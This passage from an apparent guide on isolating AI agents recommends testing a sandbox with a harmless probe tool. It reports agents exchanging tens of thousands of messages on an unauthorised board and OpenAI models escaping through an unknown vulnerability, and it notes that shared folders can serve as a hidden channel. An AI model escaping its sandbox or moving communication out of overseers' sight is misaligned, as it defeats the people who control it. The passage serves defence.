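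Blocking the internet also doesn't isolate agents from one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. In a tool library, agents could exchange messages through any shared folder they can write to.

An owner can test a sandbox by adding a harmless tool that tries to open a web page, read a forbidden file and write outside its folder. All three attempts should fail with the sandbox on and succeed with it off. Without the second check, a website that is down could look like successful isolation. The test has to run where the real tools run. Claude Code's documentation warns that a command typed by the user usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the limits on the agent's commands.

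The owner should repeat the test after every update, because a changed setting or a missing package can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Such a test would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises if it were run from the right machines, but not the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's models used to escape.
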